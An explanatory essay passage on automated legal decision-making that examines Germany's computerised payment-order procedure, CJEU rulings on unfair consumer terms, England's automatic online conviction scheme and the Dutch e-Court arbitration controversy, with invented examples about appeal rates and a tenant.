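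If chatbots make claiming as easy as Briggs expects, more people will bring claims and then wait for a ruling. Faster rulings would help them. But more claims would also mean more defendants, and a defendant who wrongly loses a case that nobody would otherwise have brought is worse off than before.

Vos acknowledged in August 2026 that most countries had neither built the dedicated models they would need for machine rulings nor tested them for reliability and bias.

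The argument depends most on its fourth step, that people will appeal against errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine gets 10% of cases wrong and human judges would get 6% wrong. Suppose also that people appeal a share *t* of the machine's errors, and that judges correct 80% of the errors appealed. The share of cases that end wrongly is then 10% × (1 − 0.8*t*), leaving aside correct rulings that a judge overturns by mistake. If people appeal half of the errors, the result is 6%, the same as for judges alone. If they appeal only one in 20, it is 9.6%, and the right of appeal makes almost no difference.

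The savings depend on who else appeals. In this example, 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong. If half of the people who lost because of those errors appeal, but only 5% of the other losers do, judges hear 95 cases. If half of all losers appeal, judges hear 500. The design therefore works well when people can tell that a ruling is wrong and act on it, which is roughly what Schwartz requires of her lawyers. If the machine made fewer mistakes than judges, appeals would not be needed to match their accuracy, and Huq's doubts would be much harder to dismiss.

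Fast rulings may make people less likely to appeal. Vos observes that a machine can reach a conclusion in seconds, while people take days or months to understand and accept it. He uses this to argue that lawyers will keep their jobs, but the same point applies to appeal deadlines. A tenant who gets her ruling within minutes of pressing a button may need longer than 14 days to see what is wrong with it.

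### Still proposals in 2026

In England the idea has so far been discussed only in speeches. In Sydney, Vos said that courts could not replace human judges without legislation. He expected that legislation to take time and people to disagree about what it should contain. He still thought people would quite likely come to accept, for economic reasons, machine-enabled decisions in small disputes at first instance.

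New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reports a more modest plan announced by the British government. AI assistants would help judges, lawyers and court staff with case management, listing and administration in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Developers had yet to build the assistants in June 2026. Schwartz's agentic referee is also an idea for a pilot.

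*Automation Within a Novel Platform for the European Small Claims Procedure* (Veersalu and Hoffmann, 2023) proposes using software to translate forms, find the right court and schedule hearings in the EU's procedure for cross-border claims of up to 5,000 euros. It does not propose automated judgments, which Veersalu and Hoffmann did not consider feasible in the EU at the time because of the risk of bias and the difficulty of guaranteeing a fair trial.

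English criminal law already has something closer to a machine ruling. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows automatic convictions for some minor offences when the defendant pleads guilty online.

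## Automated payment orders in Germany and automatic convictions in England

Germany has used a rule-based computer system to handle undisputed debts since 1982. A creditor fills in a form, the computer produces a court order, and a debtor who twice fails to respond must pay much as if a judge had ruled. England's automatic online conviction is also rule-based and involves no judge, but the defendant has to ask for it.

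### From the form to the bailiff

The German Code of Civil Procedure sets out the payment order procedure (*Mahnverfahren*) from section 688 onwards. Suppose the landlord decides that the tenant's deposit did not cover the whole carpet and claims another 600 euros from her.

He applies to the central payment order court for the place where he lives, not where the tenant lives. On the form, he gives the parties' names, the amount and a brief description of the claim. According to the European e-Justice Portal, he does not have to send evidence or use a lawyer, and there is no upper limit on the sum, unlike in Estonia. He can't use the procedure if he hasn't yet done what he owes in return for the money or if her address is unknown. Lenders can't use it for consumer credit at an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate.

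A program then checks the application and can find an empty box or a forbidden type of claim. Šijanski and Barber explain in a legal article on the procedure that it does not check whether the creditor's facts would support the claim. The program has no information about the carpet, so it could not assess the claim even if the law required it.

If the application passes, the court issues an order for payment and sends it to the tenant with a form for objecting. Under Section 692 of the Code, the order must include a notice that the court has not examined whether the landlord is entitled to the money. The tenant has two weeks after receiving the order to pay or object. The landlord can't use this first order to send a bailiff, so it works more like an official final demand.

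Objecting is free and requires no documents, according to the town of Gerlingen near Stuttgart, which explains the procedure to its residents (Stadt Gerlingen, 2026). The tenant need not give reasons, and a late objection still counts if the court has not yet issued the next order. Her objection blocks that order, but a lawsuit starts only if one side requests it. The landlord can do so in advance on his original application. The case then goes to an ordinary court, which gives him two weeks to set out his claim properly. If neither side requests a lawsuit, the tenant keeps her 600 euros and no one decides who damaged the carpet.

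If she stays silent, the landlord can apply for an enforcement order once the two weeks are over. He must declare any payments she has made. According to *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*, by the Catholic welfare organisation Caritas, he has six months to apply, and the court again issues the order without examining the substance of the claim. The enforcement order is the machine ruling, and the landlord can take it to a bailiff straight away.

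The tenant then has another two weeks to object to the enforcement order. If she does, the court must pass the case on without waiting for a request, and a judge hears it from the beginning. Meanwhile the order remains enforceable unless the judge suspends it, so she may have to pay before the judge decides the case. If she misses the deadline through no fault of her own, for example because she is in hospital, she can ask the court to accept a late objection. Otherwise the order becomes final, and the landlord can enforce it for 30 years.

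The first stages, from the application to the enforcement order, take 42 days on average, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by Baden-Württemberg's statistical office. A tenant who spends two months abroad could miss the order for payment and come home with the enforcement order already on its way.

### The check that nobody makes

Until 1977, a German court officer had to check that the creditor's account, if true, would mean the debt was owed. Parliament then abolished this check, which made the work much easier to automate. The automated procedure started at the local court in Stuttgart on 1 October 1982, and the other states adopted it over the following years. By January 2026, courts in every state processed these cases by machine, according to Europäisches Justizportal's *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl*. The Code allows courts to issue automated orders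 under the court's seal without a signature.

German law gives the enforcement order the same force as a default judgment, but without the check that a judge must make before giving one. The judge must ask whether the claimant's account, if true, entitles the claimant to win. If the landlord sued in the ordinary way and wrote that the carpet was 20 years old and he wanted the full price of a new one, a judge could refuse him some or all of the money even if the tenant said nothing. In the automated procedure, he can enter a claim for 600 euros without giving the carpet's age.

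There are good reasons to leave the check out. Most people who receive an order for a phone bill or a gym membership probably owe the money, and having an official read every file would raise costs for the creditor and eventually the debtor. Creditors also take some risk in making a false claim, since it can amount to fraud. Debtors know whether they joined the gym, so the procedure relies on them to identify the bad claims.

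People still work in the payment order courts. *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2026), a follow-up report by Bavaria's audit office (ORH), reports that the state's central court in Coburg has cut data entry posts as fewer forms arrive on paper. The justice ministry told the auditors that electronic messages also created work, because staff had to prepare data and sort out technical problems. The auditors found this strange because the system should handle electronic applications on its own. They also complained, for the second time, that the ministry had not explained how many caseworkers it needed when the computer was processing a growing share of applications from start to finish.

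According to the statistical office, scanners in Baden-Württemberg can read up to 70 barcoded applications a minute, while an official needs about seven minutes to type in a paper form. The office assumes that most of the forms typed in by hand come from private individuals. An official might therefore spend several minutes on a handwritten claim from the landlord, but only to copy his figures into the computer.

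### Millions of applications and few objections

Creditors in Germany filed 4,691,363 applications for payment orders in 2022, 13% more than the year before, according to Senatsverwaltung für Justiz und Verbraucherschutz Berlin's *Geschäftsentwicklungen und Verfahrensdauer in den Zivil-, Straf- und öffentlich-rechtlichen Gerichtsbarkeiten* (2024), a report to the Berlin parliament. German local courts received 715,384 ordinary civil cases that year, so there were more than six applications for every local court lawsuit.

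More recent figures for individual states show an increase. JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026), a table from the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, counts 1,802,138 cases in 2025, 42% more than in 2021. Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz's *Übersicht über den Geschäftsanfall in der ordentlichen Gerichtsbarkeit* (2026) shows a rise in Hesse from 429,312 cases in 2023 to 614,987 in 2025. Creditors apply where they are based, so a single large debt collector could change a state's total by moving its office, and these figures are a poor measure of how many people in Hesse are in debt.

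Private individuals like the landlord filed only about 15,000 of the 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023, or 4%. Companies filed 195,000, lawyers and debt collectors filed another 112,000, and public bodies filed most of the rest.

The Berlin report counts applications but not objections, so it is harder to establish how many debtors object. Since 1982 the Stuttgart court has completed about 30 million cases and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders. In the remaining third, the debtor objected or paid, or the creditor gave up. So at most about a third of debtors can have blocked the whole claim at the first opportunity, and the true share is probably much smaller.

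Court records from Bavaria allow a low estimate of how often debtors object. Local courts there finished 106,798 civil cases in 2023, and 26,475 of them, about a quarter, had started as payment order cases, according to Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz's *Justizstatistik in Zivilsachen, Familiensachen, Straf- und Bußgeldverfahren* (2025). The share was the same in 2022. If it also held across Germany in 2022, roughly 178,000 payment order cases ended up before a local judge, or about 4% of the number of applications. The true rate of objections is higher, because this estimate leaves out larger claims, which went to the regional courts, and cases the creditor dropped after an objection. The figures also do not show how many of the debtors who did not object had a good defence.

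The second chance to object seems to matter. Of the 26,475 Bavarian cases that reached a judge, 6,175 did so after the court had issued an enforcement order. Those debtors, nearly a quarter of the total, would have been too late if the law had given them only one chance to object.

### Why debtors stay silent

The Court of Justice of the European Union does not accept that a consumer's failure to object to a payment order settles the claim. The court interprets EU law for national judges, and much of its work on payment orders concerns a 1993 directive under which unfair terms in consumer contracts do not bind the consumer. An unfair term might charge extreme interest on late payments. But a consumer who doesn't object to a payment order never gets to challenge the term.

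The leading case is *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10), decided in June 2012. Joaquín Calderón Camino had borrowed 30,000 euros to buy a car and fallen behind on his payments. His contract set interest on late payments at 29%. The bank applied to a Spanish court in Sabadell for a payment order. Calderón Camino had not objected, but the judge considered the rate unfair and cut it to 19%. The bank appealed, and the appeal court asked the European Court of Justice whether a judge could intervene when the consumer had not objected.

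The judges answered that it could. National law must allow a court dealing with a payment order to make an own-motion check, looking for unfair terms even if the defendant has not raised them, provided the court already has the necessary facts and law. The judges saw a "significant risk" that consumers would not object, because the deadline might be too short or the cost of a lawsuit might put them off when the debt was small. Consumers might also not know their rights or understand their extent, and the creditor's application might include too little information about the claim.

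The ruling went against the Sabadell judge on one point, holding that a court that finds a term unfair must leave it out and may not rewrite it. If courts could rewrite the term, a lender would risk losing only the excess and would have every reason to try charging 29%.

In Spain, a registrar rather than a judge normally handled payment orders and closed the case if the debtor stayed silent. The creditor then had an enforceable order, and the judge asked to enforce it could no longer examine the contract. In *Finanmadrid* (C-49/14), decided in 2016, the European court held that this broke EU law, because the enforcing judge had to be able to check for unfair terms if the registrar had no power to do so. Spain had already changed its law to require registrars to pass claims against consumers to a judge before asking for payment.

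The registrar in that case was a qualified human, so replacing the computer with an official would not have been enough. The court required somebody who had the power to refuse the creditor and who would look at the contract.

### Objections that consumers can afford to make

In the Polish case *Profi Credit Polska* (C-176/17), a lender had required its customer to sign a promissory note, a document promising to pay a sum, and used it to get a payment order without showing the Polish court the loan agreement. The customer had two weeks to object and present his arguments and evidence. He also had to pay three-quarters of the court fee, three times as much as the lender had paid to start the case. The EU Court of Justice held in 2018 that a court could not issue payment orders without being able to check the loan agreement when objecting was so difficult.

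A German debtor is better off than that customer because she can object twice, free of charge and without giving reasons. As a substitute for the missing check, this right to object is about as strong as such a right can be. Some of the European court's concerns still apply. Her two-week deadline is shorter than the 20 days that Spanish debtors had in 2012. If she objects and then loses the lawsuit, she will usually have to pay for it. The brief description on the creditor's form also does little to help her find out whether a charge is unlawful.

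The court has not always required a check. In *ERSTE Bank Hungary* (C-32/14, 2015), it let Hungarian notaries make certain loan agreements enforceable without examining them for unfair terms, because the borrower could still ask a court to examine them. It said that EU law did not require national courts to make up for a consumer's complete inactivity. This is not easy to reconcile with *Banco Español*, where the consumer had also been inactive. One possible explanation is that the Hungarian borrower could still go before a judge with full powers after the notary had acted, whereas an unopposed payment order may become final.

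Later rulings made unopposed payment orders less final. The court decided *SPV Project 1503* (C-693/19) in 2022, together with another Italian case. Italian law treated an unopposed order as settling that the contract was valid, even though the judge who issued it had given no reasons on the point. The European judges held that the court enforcing the order must still be able to check for unfair terms. In April 2023 Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, set out how to apply this ruling. A judge who issues an order against a consumer must state that the check has taken place and warn the consumer that the chance to complain will expire. If the order does not mention the check, the enforcement judge must examine the contract and give the consumer 40 days to object.

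None of these references came from Germany, where the application doesn't include the contract and the order carries a notice that the court has not examined the claim. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice gave borrowers some protection by holding that a lender could not rely on an enforcement order for an immorally expensive loan if it had chosen the automated procedure to avoid a judge who would have rejected the claim. Parliament then excluded high-interest consumer credit from the procedure. A program can apply that exclusion by comparing the interest rate on the form with a limit, but it can't detect an unfair fee or penalty in a contract it never receives. If the logic of the Italian cases applies in full, a German court may have to check the contract for unfair terms when the creditor seeks to enforce the order, possibly years later.

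### What automation and the contract have to do with each other

EU legislation permits automated payment orders. A 2006 regulation created the European order for payment, a procedure for collecting debts across borders. Under Article 8, the court examines the creditor's form to see whether the claim appears to be founded, and this examination "may take the form of an automated procedure". The creditor describes its evidence but does not send it, and the debtor has 30 days to object.

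In *Bondora* (C-453/18), decided in December 2019, the European court ruled that a judge asked to issue an order of this kind may ask the creditor for the loan agreement to check it for unfair terms. Bondora, an Estonian lender, had applied for such orders against consumers in Spain. The Spanish judges wanted to see the loan agreements, but under Spanish law creditors did not have to submit documents and courts were not supposed to accept them.

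So a court may automate the examination, and a judge may also interrupt it to ask for a contract, but it is not obvious how both can work at once. A computer could send every claim against a consumer to a judge, as Spanish registrars now must, but most of the cases that make automation worthwhile are against consumers. Alternatively, the creditor could upload the contract with each application, and software could look for suspicious terms. That would take more work than reading a dozen boxes on a form, and someone would still have to decide whether a suspicious term was unfair. Estonia's judges faced the same problem when they stopped processing payday loan claims.

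The problem hardly arises for claims between businesses, because the directive protects only consumers. A wholesaler could use a fully automated procedure to pursue a restaurant for an unpaid invoice, and none of these cases would prevent it.

### Pleading guilty to a computer

The English scheme applies to crime, but only to the most minor offences. Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* creates the "automatic online conviction option". When a train company prosecutes a passenger for travelling without a ticket, for example, it sends her a written charge, and she receives an electronic notification offering the option. If she accepts, she pleads guilty online and agrees to the conviction and the penalty. Under the Act, she is convicted "by virtue of accepting", without a magistrate first reading the charge or software weighing any evidence.

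The option is open only to adults and companies. The offence must be a summary one, meaning that magistrates rather than a jury deal with it, and it must not carry a prison sentence. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, must name each offence in regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. While the bill was going through Parliament, the government said it would start with three offences: travelling on a train without a ticket, doing the same on a tram, and fishing with a rod and line without a licence.

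The regulations set the fine in advance, and for driving offences could add a fixed number of penalty points. They can set different fines for different circumstances. But the Act lets the prosecutor decide the compensation, up to a maximum in the regulations, and the costs of the prosecution. In the passenger's case, the train company would decide how much she owed it in costs. Once the system has recorded her acceptance, she gets a notice listing the sums and has 28 days to pay.

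The software has a smaller role than the name "automatic conviction" suggests. Parliament and ministers set the fine, the prosecutor sets the rest of what is owed, and the passenger pleads guilty. The software confirms that she has accepted and sends the notice. This is still a machine ruling, but it leaves very little room for machine error.

The passenger could get it wrong, though. The railway byelaws give her a defence if she got on at a station where no working machine or office could sell her a ticket. She may not know that, or may think that arguing about it isn't worth a day off work.

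The Act also creates a risk of impersonation, because it treats an acceptance that purports to come from the accused as coming from her. If a flatmate opened the notification and accepted it in her name, the accused would be convicted and would need to go to a magistrates' court to have the conviction set aside.

### Setting a conviction aside

A magistrates' court can set aside an automatic conviction if it appears unjust. The passenger or the prosecutor can apply for this, or the court can act on its own, and the Act sets no deadline. A single magistrate may grant the application, but one inclined to refuse it must leave the decision to a court of more than one magistrate, where both sides must have the opportunity to attend and speak. The original charge survives, so the passenger may have to face it again, this time with a chance to plead not guilty.

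The court can also set aside a penalty if the amount is unjust. It may then impose any sentence that would have been available after an early guilty plea, so the new sentence could in principle be higher than the original penalty.

The Act's consequential amendments also bar the usual appeal to the Crown Court against the conviction or the automatic penalty. A defendant can appeal only against a new sentence that magistrates have substituted. The bar on appealing the conviction changes little, because someone who pleads guilty before magistrates in the ordinary way normally can't appeal against the conviction either. But that person can appeal against the sentence, whereas the passenger who accepted her conviction online must instead persuade magistrates that her fine was unjust, although she agreed to it in advance.

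### The argument in Parliament

The government first proposed the scheme in 2016 and included it in a 2017 bill, which lapsed when that year's election was called. The scheme met much the same criticism when it came back in 2021.

Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group for the rights of people accused of crimes, objected in a briefing for the second reading that cases would be dealt with "entirely online and without any court involvement". Opposition members and other critics feared that people would plead guilty to get the matter over with, without legal advice and without understanding how a conviction could affect a job application. A magistrate in a courtroom may notice that a defendant is confused or ill, which is harder to detect through an online form. Some also worried that ministers would start with fishing licence offences and later add more serious ones.

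Ministers replied that the option was voluntary, since any defendant could choose a magistrate instead, and that the online system would explain the consequences before anyone accepted. The first offences were simple, and the same fine would generally be appropriate for each case. Any extension to other offences would need a vote in both Houses, and magistrates could undo an unjust conviction.

The fact that the scheme is voluntary is a strong answer to the objection that it takes away a hearing. It is a weaker answer to the worry about haste, since people can freely make a bad choice. Critics wanted the scheme to exclude recordable offences, which go on the police's national database, but the Act doesn't do so. It excludes offences that carry imprisonment, and some offences that don't are still recordable.

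A magistrate might not have added much. Since 2015, the single justice procedure has allowed one magistrate to deal with minor offences in private, using only written evidence. In August 2024 the Chief Magistrate declared a group of fare evasion convictions void because train companies had used the procedure for an offence it did not cover. About 74,000 people had convictions of the same kind. Magistrates had dealt with all of those cases, but a program that checked each charge against a list of permitted offences would have rejected them.

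### Law in force without any known cases

*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought section 3 into force on 7 November 2023, and it remains in force in 2026. The regulations don't name any offences, so nobody can be convicted automatically until ministers get both Houses to approve a separate list. There is no clear sign that they have done so, and the three offences announced during the debates are best regarded as a plan. There are no figures for how many defendants have accepted automatic conviction, asked a court to set a conviction aside, or succeeded in having one set aside.

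In Germany, by contrast, it is still hard to find out how often debtors object, even after more than 40 years of cases. The courts record in every file whether the debtor objected, so the information must exist, but the published tables mostly cover workload.

### What happens to people who do nothing

The two schemes treat silence in opposite ways. If the German tenant ignores both orders, the computer-issued enforcement order binds her and the landlord can send the bailiff. If the English passenger ignores the notification, that does not count as acceptance, and her case stays in the single justice procedure, where a magistrate will probably decide it on the papers. She may well lose, but a human will have considered her case, however briefly.

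That difference matters because, as the European court reasoned in *Banco Español*, people who are short of time, afraid of the costs or unaware of their rights are likely to do nothing. Under the English rule, doing nothing at least does not commit them to the automated result. But the same pressures could push someone into accepting it. A passenger who can't afford to miss work might accept a fixed fine that settles the case that evening, even if the ticket machine was broken.

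Requiring the debtor's consent would not work for ordinary debts. A debtor who could stop the process by doing nothing would have a strong reason to do nothing, and the creditor would again have to wait for a judge. Criminal prosecutions don't have this problem, because the state can continue without the defendant's agreement.

Once the computer's result is binding, the German debtor has the simpler remedy. For two weeks she can send the case to a judge without giving a reason, and the landlord then has to prove his claim. The English passenger has to show that her conviction is unjust, after pleading guilty. But she has longer to act, and can still apply to the court if she finds out about the byelaw a year later, when an employer asks about the conviction.

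## The Dutch e-Court and automated arbitration of consumer debts

The Dutch e-Court was a private body, whereas state courts run the German and English schemes. Until early 2018, it used software to rule on unpaid bills, most of them from health insurers. Legally this was arbitration, in which two sides agree to have a private individual decide their dispute instead of a court. Customers had agreed to it in the standard terms of their insurance, which few are likely to have read. If a customer didn't respond to a claim, the software produced a ruling in an arbitrator's name, and a state court then decided whether the insurer could enforce it.

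### From virtual court to debt collection

Henriëtte Nakad, a former lawyer at the firm NautaDutilh, launched e-Court in 2009. According to the legal news site Advocatie, e-Court charged 375 euros per case and guaranteed a ruling within eight weeks. The justice ministry and the Council for the Judiciary, which oversees the running of the Dutch courts, criticised e-Court. Nakad replied that it complied fully with Dutch law.

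e-Court originally gave "binding advice", which in Dutch law has only the force of a contract, so a creditor couldn't send a bailiff to enforce it. *Geschillen als handelswaar* (Bauw, 2018) explains that e-Court tried to get round this by having a notary record each decision in a deed that bailiffs could enforce. The government objected that notaries must make sure people accept such a deed deliberately and freely, and a reference in standard terms did not show that they had. The professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs then forbade their members to take part.

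e-Court switched to arbitration, but the question of consent came up again. Netjes and Lodder (2019), in *e-Court*, describe a case from 2011 in which the debtor received a letter saying that e-Court would decide unless he chose a state court. The contract had never mentioned arbitration, and the court held that doing nothing was not the same as agreeing. A year later, a court accepted a clause that a company had added to its terms after the customer signed, because the company had told the customer, who didn't object. The customer had stayed silent in both cases, but in the later one the clause was at least in the contract.

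At first e-Court also took employment disputes and other claims of up to 100,000 euros. From 2014 it handled only debt collection, and it grew quickly. Netjes and Lodder report that it had 20,000 cases in 2017 and expected more than 40,000 in 2018. By January 2018, 94% of Dutch health insurers named e-Court in their standard terms, as did the online shop Bol.com. Health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands, and customers who disliked the clause had few other insurers to choose from.

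These figures are uncertain. The 94% came from e-Court itself, and some of those insurers never sent it a case. When members of parliament asked how many cases e-Court handled, it refused to tell the minister, calling the number commercially sensitive. He replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Groothuizen en Pia Dijkstra* (2018), a record of questions from the lower house, that the insurers using e-Court had each sent it between 6,500 and more than 20,000 cases in 2017, so the total must have been well above 20,000. The lower figure may count only the rulings, since some customers settled after receiving a summons.

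Companies used e-Court mainly to save money. According to van Gelder, in *Online Dispute Resolution*, a company claiming between 500 and 12,500 euros in 2018 paid the state court a fee of 476 euros. e-Court charged 85 euros plus VAT for claims of up to 5,000 euros, and enforcing its ruling cost another 124 euros in court fees, for a total of about 209 euros. For claims under 500 euros, the state court was cheaper, at 119 euros.

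e-Court was not especially fast. It promised a ruling within eight weeks, while van Gelder cites a 2012 study of 299 cases in which creditors got a default judgment from a state court after 26 days on average. The courts' own annual report for 2017 gave an average of six weeks. Nor was a default judgment expensive to produce. Netjes and Lodder cite a lawyer's estimate of 12 euros, so much of the saving came from avoiding the state's fees, and a cut in those fees would have given creditors much of the same benefit without any new software.

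### What happened to an unpaid premium

Suppose the tenant from the deposit dispute owes her health insurer 600 euros in premiums. The arbitration clause in her policy allows the insurer to take her to e-Court, but gives her a month to choose a state court once the insurer does so. Under Article 6:236(n) of the Dutch Civil Code, an arbitration clause in a consumer's standard terms counts as unfair if it doesn't give her that month.

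The summons came from GGN, a bailiffs' organisation that also collects debts for companies. The letter Netjes and Lodder describe began by calling the recipient to arbitration. Under point five, she could choose the district court instead by writing to GGN within a month, though in practice GGN also accepted emails. She could avoid e-Court's fee by paying within two weeks, and the letter included a diagram of her options. If she did nothing, her case stayed with e-Court.

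When the month was over, the tenant had from nine on a Monday morning until five that Friday afternoon to respond. She could upload documents, or post them if she had no internet access, and she could challenge the choice of arbitrator within three days. A party who wanted a hearing had to say so by Wednesday afternoon, but van Gelder notes that under the 2017 rules the arbitrator had to order one only if both sides asked in writing. The tenant therefore could not insist on a hearing if her insurer didn't want one.

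If she responded, for instance because she had already paid two of the premiums, she and the insurer spent the following week answering each other's points. A human arbitrator then decided the case, so this part of the procedure was ordinary arbitration conducted online.

If she had not responded by Friday, the insurer won unless its claim seemed clearly unlawful or unfounded. Netjes and Lodder list seven automated steps:

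1. Identify the parties.
2. Establish that e-Court has the power to decide the case.
3. Confirm that the procedure followed e-Court's rules.
4. Select the right template.
5. Decide on the ruling.
6. Produce the ruling with a digital signature.
7. Determine that the claim is not unjust or unlawful.

Simple administrative software handled the first three steps, and the system made very little use of artificial intelligence. It checked for anomalies, such as very old debts, unusually high claims, or a run of small claims that might conceal improper charges. It could have flagged a very old premium, but it could not have detected that the tenant had paid two of her premiums unless the insurer's data showed it.

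A human arbitrator first checked whether the insurer's standard terms contained a valid arbitration clause and complied with consumer law, and software then processed the individual claims. Because Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, e-Court issued each automated ruling in the name of an arbitrator, who did no more than random checks, according to Netjes and Lodder.

Unless the debtor's file was among those picked at random for human review, software alone had decided her case when the ruling came out, even though the ruling carried a person's name. The insurer could not yet send a bailiff to enforce it.

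### What the state court checked

Before a creditor can enforce an arbitrator's ruling in the Netherlands, it needs a court's permission, called an exequatur. The arbitrator applied for it on the insurer's behalf, usually at the district court in Almelo. The court carried out a summary check. It could refuse permission if there was no valid arbitration agreement, if the ruling lacked a signature or reasons, or if the ruling or the way it came about violated public policy, for example because the arbitrator was biased or the debtor had no chance to be heard.

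The judge's check was closer to judicial review than to a rehearing, since the judge did not decide again whether the tenant owed 600 euros. Its advantage was that the tenant didn't have to ask for it.

Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, thought the courts' duty went further. He told the Tweede Kamer that they had to check for unfair contract terms and apply the legal limits on collection costs even when the debtor did not appear. The European Court of Justice has also required courts to make such checks on their own motion for payment orders. A judge might therefore have had to refuse permission for an excessive charge that the tenant never disputed.

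Judges disagreed about how much a summary check should cover. The judiciary had written an internal recommendation on e-Court's rulings, but individual judges were free to depart from it. No one knew how often judges refused permission, because the courts did not record outcomes in a way that showed it.

e-Court would have preferred fewer checks. It repeatedly tried to combine all of one creditor's cases in order to pay a single court fee. A district court ruled in 2013 that each debtor's case needed its own exequatur, even when the creditor was the same. That made the process dearer, but a judge who had to approve hundreds of debts in one go would hardly have noticed a wrong charge in one of them.

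### The reports of January 2018

In January 2018, two social counsellors, André Moerman and Bart Houkes, published a report calling for an end to commercial justice. Social counsellors give free advice on matters such as benefits and housing, and Moerman said their clients were often unable to conduct a case online. That month, Investico's investigative journalists published their findings on e-Court in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, and the television programme Nieuwsuur also reported on it.

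Two Socialist members of parliament put the findings to Dekker. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk* (2018), which contains their questions and his answers, describes a customer, Dennis, who had never realised that he could still choose an ordinary court. His father had read the letter and thought there was no way out of it.

One arbitrator, Blokland, had reportedly told the journalists that he didn't check whether documents were correct, never spoke to the parties and signed rulings without looking at them. Asked about this, Dekker neither confirmed nor disputed it, but said fully automated decisions without a judge were a matter of concern. Netjes and Lodder mention random checks, which are compatible with Blokland's account only if somebody else carried them out or he was describing the typical case. Either way, his signature would have given the debtor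 a false impression of how much a person had done.

According to the MPs, GGN charged debtors 133 euros for the summons and demanded the money after two weeks, when debtors still had two weeks left to choose a state court. They also cited an example in which the procedure started after three weeks, before that period had ended. e-Court told the minister, Dekker, that its software made an early start impossible. Dekker found that bailiffs had no right to charge debtors for the summons, because calling someone to arbitration was not one of their official duties. Netjes and Lodder, who defend e-Court on most points, agree with him on this.

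An unlawful charge of 133 euros would have added more than a fifth to the tenant's debt of 600 euros. If GGN charged everyone the same amount, software that looks for deviations would not have flagged any single case as abnormal.

### Who paid for e-Court

Critics also asked how e-Court could charge 85 euros for a case when the exequatur alone cost 124 euros. e-Court said this was confidential. Netjes and Lodder find the secrecy "a bit odd" and conclude that the companies must have covered the difference and probably paid more.

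That matters because e-Court decided disputes between those companies and their customers. Bauw writes that e-Court had commercial contracts with the companies that supplied its cases, and that an arbitrator who rejected too many claims could put those contracts at risk. e-Court told the minister that it did not depend on the insurers financially. In an interview with Netjes and Lodder, it also denied having any contractual relations with the companies. That denial is hard to reconcile with Netjes and Lodder's own explanation of where the money came from.

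No evidence has emerged of an arbitrator favouring an insurer, but outsiders could hardly have found any, because e-Court published neither its rulings nor a list of its arbitrators until the criticism in early 2018. Arbitrators' rulings are usually confidential, and companies often choose arbitration for that reason. Bauw thinks confidentiality makes sense between two companies that choose their arbitrators together and can look after themselves. A customer who owes a few hundred euros has no say in who decides her case, and without published rulings she can't find out whether anyone in her position has ever won.

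She couldn't use e-Court against her insurer either. If it refused to reimburse a hospital bill, she had to go to a state court or a complaints body for health insurance.

Frits Bakker, who chaired the Council for the Judiciary, also criticised e-Court, calling it an opaque black box. Four months earlier, he had said that most lawsuits could in future be handled automatically and that a robot judge could work fast, efficiently and cheaply. The two positions may be consistent, since a state court could publish its software's rulings. But his change of tone made it easier for e-Court to portray the courts as a rival protecting their own business.

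### The minister's five concerns

Dekker gave his own assessment on 16 April 2018, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018). He welcomed digital arbitration in principle and thought that e-Court could contribute to quick and affordable solutions, but he listed five concerns:

- Debtors might not be getting the full month to choose a state court.
- Only the insurer could bring a case.
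- Decisions were fully automated, which European data protection law restricts.
- e-Court had given itself more freedom to combine cases than the law on arbitration provides.
- It was unknown how far e-Court checked for unfair terms and unlawful collection costs.

The most damaging problem is that an insurer's customers lost the state court's check on unfair terms, unless e-Court or the judge in Almelo checked the terms instead. The minister responsible for legal protection did not know whether e-Court checked them, and judges disagreed about whether they should do so themselves.

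Two days later, e-Court issued a press release with a headline announcing the minister's appreciation of e-Court. Bauw cites this as an example of how selectively e-Court responded to its critics.

### The defence

Netjes and Lodder at first largely agreed with the social counsellors. After testing the procedure against the European Convention's right to a fair trial, they concluded that most of the objections were political. Dutch law allows arbitration clauses in insurance terms, though people may dislike finding them there.

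Netjes and Lodder's central argument is that the month's delay let e-Court's customers choose a court after the dispute had started, whereas a normal arbitration clause takes away that right before any dispute exists. The letter told customers about this choice in clear language, though Netjes and Lodder would have put it at the top rather than under point five, because such letters tend to overwhelm people.

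Their own article weakens this defence. They write that silence is too weak a basis for giving up a right as important as access to a court, and that e-Court should ask for explicit consent if it ever reopened. Requiring explicit consent would have been a fundamental change, because according to GGN only 12% of defendants responded to the claim. The software therefore decided most cases because people had done nothing. If the rate applied to all 20,000 cases in 2017, about 17,600 people didn't respond.

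The share of people who opted out would be more informative, because it would show how many preferred a state court, but neither e-Court's defenders nor its critics give that figure. In its comments on a draft of the law, the Dutch association of judges and prosecutors (NVvR) had already questioned whether adding a one-month wait to standard terms protected consumers enough.

Netjes and Lodder also point out that a human arbitrator decided every case in which the debtor responded, and software handled only the rest. Most debt cases in the state courts also end in default judgments. According to Netjes and Lodder, the court's registry approves these almost automatically, and the judge who signs them does not calculate anything either. Netjes and Lodder argue that e-Court's software examined every claim for anomalies, whereas the courts checked claims at random.

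This is a fair reason to doubt that a state judge would have studied the tenant's file, but it is weaker evidence that e-Court protected her equally well. Kathalijne Buitenweg, a Green MP, told parliament that, according to the social counsellors' report, judges usually reached different conclusions from e-Court. The record of that debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Rechtspraak*, contains no figures to support her, but judges who rubber-stamped claims would not have disagreed with e-Court often.

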